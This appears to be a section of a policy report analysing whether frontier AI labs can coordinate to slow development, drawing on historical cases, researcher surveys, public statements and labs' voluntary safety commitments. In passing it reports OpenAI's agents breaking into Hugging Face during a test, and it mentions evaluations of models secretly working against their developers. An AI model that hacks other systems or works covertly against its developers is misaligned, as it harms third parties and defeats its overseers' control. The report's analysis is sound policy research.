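DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was useful even though it was partly self-interested. Similarly, even if David Sacks is right that Anthropic wants rules that favour large labs, those rules are not necessarily bad. But DuPont had other products to sell and could replace CFCs with something that did the same job, whereas frontier labs have no safe substitute ready that would earn as much as more powerful AI.

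### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Who had to agree | Cost of restraint | Could others see cheating? | Penalty for cheating | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few labs in four countries | Credit and funding | Yes, in print | None | German invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| Fission, 1940 | American labs and journals | Delayed credit | Yes, in print | Editors could hold a paper | War in Europe |
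| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing field | Up to two years' delay, better labs | Partly | Conditions on federal grants from 1976 | None |
| Mirror life | A few labs and funders | A distant research goal | Untested | Funders could refuse support | None |
| Responsible Care | Many chemical firms | Little for firms that did nothing | Hardly, within the programme | None at first | Bhopal |
| Nuclear operators | A few dozen companies | Upgrades and inspections | Yes | Insurance costs, peer pressure, a regulator | Three Mile Island |
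| CFCs | A few large producers, then governments | Moderate, with substitutes coming | Mostly | National laws and trade limits | Antarctic ozone hole |

A shared shock helped in several cases, but it wasn't enough for the chemical firms, and the biologists paused without one. The two groups of scientists who successfully held back gave up little money and expected to resume their work or publish it later. Where restraint cost companies more, it worked best when somebody could check on them and a government could intervene.

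There are fewer frontier labs than there were nuclear operators, which should make agreement easier. But the labs are worse off on the other points. Slowing down would delay their main product, and a secret training run doesn't appear in a journal. Their one shared scare came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, but it was far less serious than Bhopal.

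Embedded evaluators could do for AI labs some of what INPO's inspectors do for nuclear plants. Like nuclear operators, the labs depend to some extent on each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws or public anger on all of them. But nuclear operators created INPO after an accident that frightened the country and left the industry intact. If the first serious AI accident could be one that nobody recovers from, the labs would have to set up inspections before it happens.

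## What each group says it believes

AI labs are more likely to slow down together if the people who run, staff, fund and regulate them agree on how dangerous AI is and what would make it safer. Surveys show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously but disagree about how fast development should go. There is much less evidence about what politicians and investors think.

### AI researchers

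Katja Grace, who asked why a few company heads couldn't simply agree to pause, has led AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest round took place in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies.

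Respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the most general version of this question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because some people gave much higher figures. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

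Despite this worry, respondents were split on whether AI development should slow down. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% picked a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. The share who picked a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

Only about one in ten of the people invited replied. At worst, if none of the others saw at least a 10% risk, the 51% of respondents who did would make up about 4% of everyone invited. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains why the true share is unlikely to be near 4%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave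 the same median risk as everyone else, 5%, and they are very unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction. Grace is defending her own survey, and these checks come from the 2023 round, but the last one is good evidence against a large bias.

The survey probably includes too few staff from frontier labs, because these labs publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to choose whom to survey. This is a bigger problem for predicting what labs will do. The answers are also almost two years old.

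More recent polls of researchers are much smaller. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll, but says more than half wanted to slow or stop development. With so few respondents, either figure could be off by about ten percentage points by chance alone, so the poll can't show whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

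About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found a similar mixture in 2023, when 59% of the researchers who were pessimistic overall still gave extremely good outcomes a chance of 5% or more. People who hope AI will bring cures and prosperity have a reason to dislike delay, even if they also fear a disaster.

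Small changes in wording can change survey answers a lot. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the equivalent date for automating every *occupation* was 2098. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Answers also depend on whether a survey mentions extinction. Portfolio cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher can think that a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

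### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of a late 2025 study of a separate group of 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds.

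| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Human extinction or permanent, severe loss of power, at any time | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event, by 2050 | 62% |
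| General public, 2026 | The same | 35% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |

These figures describe very different disasters, so a headline about "the chance of an AI catastrophe" means little without the definition. The Delphi result is particularly easy to misread. If its 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one led to a catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. If they all described the same event, the combined chance could be only a little above 10%. It must be somewhere in between, since risks such as cyberattacks and competition between developers overlap.

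The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both explained that rapid progress leaves politics and society less time to adapt. These forecasts appear to support the case for pacing, but they don't show how much safer the rapid world would become if labs agreed to delay their next models by a year. The two scenarios assume very different levels of capability: in the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

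The forecasters' record doesn't settle whose forecasts to trust. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded 169 superforecasters and subject experts for accurate predictions and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI models actually reached on three tests, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' expectations of slow progress, but they could still be right that humans will stay in control.

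### What happened when sceptics and worried experts argued

The tournament had shown large disagreements about AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were worried about it. Its summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, puts the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group's at 20%.

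The participants explained their reasoning to each other and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

In the two-lab example, a gap this large would mean that a worried lab head has L at 25 and always paces, while a sceptic acts as though L were about 0.15 and always races. Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who holds either view, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. But they spent far more time on one another's arguments than most company heads or legislators can, so a single summit is unlikely to produce a common estimate.

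### People inside the labs

Most of the evidence about lab staff comes from people who chose to speak. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a figure of about 50% but no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate depends on whether people cooperate, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

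Irving is also one of 12 current and former lab employees in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. Members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

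Audience members surveyed before a public event at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, along with changes in wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

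Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and who also worked at OpenAI, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them but "are locked in a race to get there first". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes his claim that executives express fear in private but choose moderate words for the press. This is the account of one person who had just left in protest. If he is right about Anthropic, greater awareness of the danger won't be enough to make its staff slow down.

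### The public, politicians and investors

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that humans would lose control of it. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

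These answers don't fit easily with the 2026 panel, where members of the public gave only a 35% chance that AI would cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is a far smaller disaster than the one the polls asked about. The polls and the panel differ in both their samples and the task they set. People can answer "somewhat likely" because they are uneasy, without having a definite probability in mind, so the polls are better evidence that Americans are uneasy than that most of them expect to die.

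Polls about policy are more directly useful to politicians. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites one by the AI Policy Institute, an organisation that favours regulation, in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down. 65% still wanted US companies to pace development if China won't agree to a common speed. A politician who supports restraint therefore need not expect a hostile public, though voters who favour a slowdown may care more about prices or jobs.

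It is harder to know what politicians and investors believe because no one regularly surveys either group with AI Impacts' questions. Their decisions don't reliably show their beliefs. A legislator who votes against a safety law may doubt the danger, or may fear it but consider China a greater one. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in November may think the risk is exaggerated, or may believe in it but reason that the company would have found another buyer. Better evidence about AI might persuade someone who doubts the danger, but an investor who already believes in it needs some assurance that other investors will hold back too.

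### Why informed people disagree

People who disagree about AI risk mostly agree that extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an automated analysis of arguments by AI's leading critics and defenders on a popular podcast, traced their differences mainly to their predictions and beliefs about cause and effect, rather than to moral values. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but the institute's long debate between sceptics and worried experts suggested the same thing.

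**Timelines.** 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 1,000 years. In the institute's study, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, compared with 40% for the worried group. The two figures are close partly because those effects include outcomes short of extinction, such as a large fall in population. But people who think dangerous AI is centuries away have no reason to delay a training run now, even if they agree that it could eventually be disastrous.

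**How hard AI is to control.** Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, and so can't inspect what the system is trying to do. He also expects that a system able to rewrite itself won't keep the goals it learned in training. If he is right, current methods will fail no matter how careful a lab is. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. Researchers between these positions may think that alignment is difficult but that a year or two of extra work could solve it. They have the strongest reason to want development slowed, since extra time matters little to someone who thinks the problem is easy or can't be solved with current methods.

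Unfamiliarity with safety research may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many skilled AI experts knew little about basic safety concepts, and those who knew least were also the least worried. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the usual 5%, which is another reason to doubt that education alone would bring experts' opinions closer together.

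**Warning signs.** Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and thought that such an event, if it happened, was equally likely to come before or after 2035. Together, these figures imply roughly a 31% chance of one by 2035. But the panel thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and a blackout might lead to stricter rules for power grids without making anyone slow down frontier AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If he is right, it would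 be reckless to wait for a smaller accident.

**Trust in rivals.** People with the same fears can also disagree about whether one lab should stop. Most signatories of the July statement presumably think that one lab can't stop alone. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop. The race models give both sides some support. People who expect rivals to take advantage think stopping would set the lab back and achieve little. Others think the lab has a duty to stop, either because they expect rivals to follow or because they refuse to help build something so dangerous.

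### Four public statements

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, asked all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and other prominent technologists signed, but the most powerful people at the leading AI companies did not, and many critics called a pause implausible, according to TIME. The labs did not pause, and Musk launched a competitor, xAI, a few months later.

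Two months after that letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and executives from Microsoft among the signers. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. They checked each signature by email or personal contact.

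The sentence helped make extinction a respectable subject for politicians and journalists, but it didn't propose a remedy. TIME noted at the time that Altman was calling for global regulation while objecting to the European Union's proposed rules. He could sign the sentence without giving up either position. All three labs went on to build much more powerful models.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did public figures from opposing political camps, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. The three lab heads who had signed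 the May 2023 statement did not sign this one. No major government has adopted the ban.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, is much closer to the industry's position. Its signatories ask for tools to slow AI research, but do not ask anybody to use them yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so Meta's leadership was now represented. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

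The personal comments in *Pacing the Frontier* show that its signatories interpret it differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants more than a set of tools and writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Joshua Achiam doesn't know what the tools should look like and hopes the rules won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, calls American support for the effort essential to the liberties of the free world. John Schulman signed to build common knowledge and would also like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

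Lab heads called for a slower pace in September, though perhaps not because of the statement. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon had resigned a few days before the lab heads made their calls.

### How much a signature proves

A signature is weak evidence of what someone believes, because signers give up so little. An Anthropic employee who signed in July was publicly agreeing with the head of the company. In the two-lab example, a lab head with L at 8 would race whatever the rival did, while one with L at 15 would gladly pace if the rival did. Both could sign a statement that AI is dangerous, so a rival who sees only a signature can't tell which kind of lab head signed.

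The signatures still have some value. After the May 2023 statement, the heads of three leading labs could no longer plausibly claim that only outsiders worried about extinction. An employee considering raising a concern can now see that more than a thousand colleagues have raised a related one. That may make it easier to speak up or refuse work, which would put more pressure on company heads than the statement itself.

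Lab heads have been most willing to sign statements that didn't ask them to give up anything immediately. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the sentence about extinction, but none of them signed the call for a six-month pause or the call for a ban. They may still have been sincere, since a person can fear AI and also think that a particular ban would fail or leave AI development to China. But a rival can't infer from a shared warning that a lab would accept any particular limit. A lab head would reveal more by publishing the conditions under which the lab would stop, including which rivals would also have to stop and what proof the lab would accept that they had.

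## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have made public safety promises since at least 2018. They wrote many of these promises themselves and usually included escape clauses, so judging whether a company kept a promise requires reading the wording closely.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

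But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and gives only a "typical" trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. Forecasters disagree widely about such odds, and when labs are a few months apart, each can believe it will succeed first. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, and in December 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic. Without proof that the condition was met, nobody can show that OpenAI broke its promise.

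### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration:

- test models for dangers, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
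- mark audio and images made by AI
- publish what models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as immediate steps to take while the government worked on regulation.

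The July version covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market, so it did not apply to a model that only matched the best ones available. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Neither version included penalties or a way to check whether companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point for an item only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

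OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
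| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of danger | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, for which 11 companies got no points. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each got at most two of the three available points, so the average is at most 21%.

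The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but many companies got those points only because they don't make models that generate either. Among the eight that do, the average was still 84%.

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help members keep their commitments. The forum may have helped its members score higher, but they are also large companies that already had more to publish. Some of the commitments also barely applied to the other companies. Salesforce, for instance, has less reason than OpenAI to guard the weights of a frontier model.

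These scores measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to safety. A company with excellent security gets no points if it keeps the details private, even though publishing them could help a thief. A company can also get a point while doing something that works against the commitment. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

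### Promises to stop at a danger line

None of the 2023 commitments required a company to stop building a dangerous model. Anthropic went further that September in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models by level of danger and sets precautions for each level. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the precautions in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year, though with different conditions for stopping.

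At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether its models had reached it.

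Most of the leading American labs have published frameworks. This was an easy commitment to keep, but two other signatories missed the deadline by more than a year. The Chinese company Z.ai still hadn't published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also urges the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

The signatories also promised to be open about how they apply their frameworks. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking this promise. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Anyone can spot such a delay by comparing publication dates, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company had quietly trained a model beyond the risk limit it had set itself.

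In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections its policy required. This took some money and effort, but the protections were ready, so the company didn't have to pause.

### How Anthropic gave up its pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 pledge applied regardless of what other labs did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic loosened the pledge in October 2024 by adding a footnote that allowed the company to lower its precautions if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent precautions. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate it.

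Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Two kinds of document replaced much of the pledge's role. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, and Anthropic reports its own progress on them. Risk Reports, due every few months, explain how dangerous its models are and how well its protections work. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports.

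Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models.
- Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger line.
- The company had hoped that its policy would encourage laws and common standards, but governments had done little.
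- Some of the strictest precautions, such as protecting model weights against the best-equipped governments, might be impossible for one company alone.

The seven outside experts who grade companies for the Index called such changes a "moving goalpost", and the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to restore the pledge. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft of the new policy, was more sympathetic but told TIME that without fixed lines the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

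The critics are right about credibility. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that its rivals might race ahead, and its pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did. The company dropped the pledge before ever having to make a pause that would hurt it. But the argument against pausing alone has some force. In Gan's model, one lab that holds back drastically achieves only about a quarter of what all three labs achieve together, and it loses a great deal by doing so.

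Like Anthropic, other companies have retreated from the safety pledges that its example had helped to spread. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

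### Promises that depend on rivals

The two-lab example helps explain why an unconditional pledge is fragile. Suppose a lab with L at 15 promises to pace whatever happens, and its rival races anyway. The lab is then half a unit worse off pacing than racing, so it will keep its promise only if breaking it would hurt it by at least half a unit in some other way, for instance because staff resign or customers leave.

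Suppose the lab promises to pace for as long as its rival does. At L = 15, it has no reason to cheat while the rival paces. But the promise may never take effect, because two labs can both make it in good faith and keep racing while each waits for the other to slow down.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute notes that a pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

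Anthropic's new condition depends on the company's position in the race, regardless of what its rivals promise. A lab with a long lead can delay and still be ahead, so the condition makes the promise easier to keep. But only one lab at a time can be far ahead of all the others. If every lab adopted the condition, at most one would have to pause, and in a race as close as the current one, none would.

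A more useful conditional promise would name the rivals that must also hold back, specify what evidence would show that they have, and set a shared start date. OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's 2024 footnote both mention rivals, but in each case the company alone judges what those rivals have done, so other labs can't rely on the condition.

### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Reviewers gave letter grades from A+ to F and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

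| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The industry is weakest in *existential safety*, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people, although several of these companies are trying to build such systems. The reviewers also criticised the safety frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds for danger, independent audits, and clear authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule its internal safety group.

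A company can get a low grade without breaking a promise, because the Index's reviewers mostly grade companies against their own idea of good practice. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI, and one of the Index's 37 indicators is support for its October 2025 call to ban superintelligence. That is a reason to treat the exact grades with caution, but one indicator can't explain six failing grades for existential safety.

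Like Wang and colleagues, the reviewers depend on what companies choose to reveal. The institute can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Both assessments put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, but their agreement partly reflects how much each company publishes.

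### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full:

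1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It looks especially at cybersecurity and at biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
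4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties, and a company could follow all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it can, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or required testing method. Each company can therefore pick an auditor it likes and agree with that auditor on what to test. The signatories do promise to meet and develop shared standards, and they accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

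Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies, and open to public checking. The accord is better targeted than the 2023 promises, since nearly all its signatories are frontier labs, and it adds a required outside check. But "robust" controls can mean almost anything, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

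The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that oversees the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force met the signatories on 3 December, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended on its behalf. They set dates for the accord's main steps, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA.

| Date | What each company should have done | How firm the wording is |
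|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for monitoring whether models behave as intended | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance | "will aim to" |

The weakest wording is in the commitment to review whether a company has kept its other commitments. A company that missed a deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president, but no fine.

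OpenAI had already begun work on the outside checks in November, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said this work supported its commitments under the accord. Apollo will test whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI expects the evaluators to publish reports, which goes beyond the accord.

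The accord alone probably doesn't explain this, because OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in. California sued the company in the same week that it announced the agreements, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Unlike the accord, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and pay for what it did.

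### Which promises lasted

Companies have mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice, named a specific action, and had results outsiders could see. They described their models' abilities and joined forums, and most of the leading American labs published safety frameworks. They did much worse on vague promises, such as helping citizens to understand AI, and on measures that outsiders can't easily see, such as security for model weights. Four leading labs weakened or withdrew the promise that required the most sacrifice, which was to stop at a danger threshold.

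Even a pledge with a precise number can go unkept if it is expensive and outsiders can't check it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to that share. Fortune's sources were unnamed people who knew the team's work, and OpenAI published no figures that could confirm or refute their account.

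Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 show that a company will sometimes keep a commitment even when doing so is moderately burdensome. But Anthropic could do this without falling behind its competitors. The commitments companies have kept are therefore weak evidence that they would keep an agreement to slow down, which would be far more burdensome and, without inspectors, much harder for outsiders to check.

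Most signatories will probably complete the steps due by 31 January 2027, because the steps are cheap and specific, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor. Stronger evidence of commitment would be a company holding back a model that was ready for release because an auditor had found a serious problem in it, even as rivals released theirs.

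## The slowdowns of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some training or a release because of safety concerns. As far as is reported, none had a promise that its rivals would do the same. These cases show how much a company will give up on its own and whether its rivals follow.

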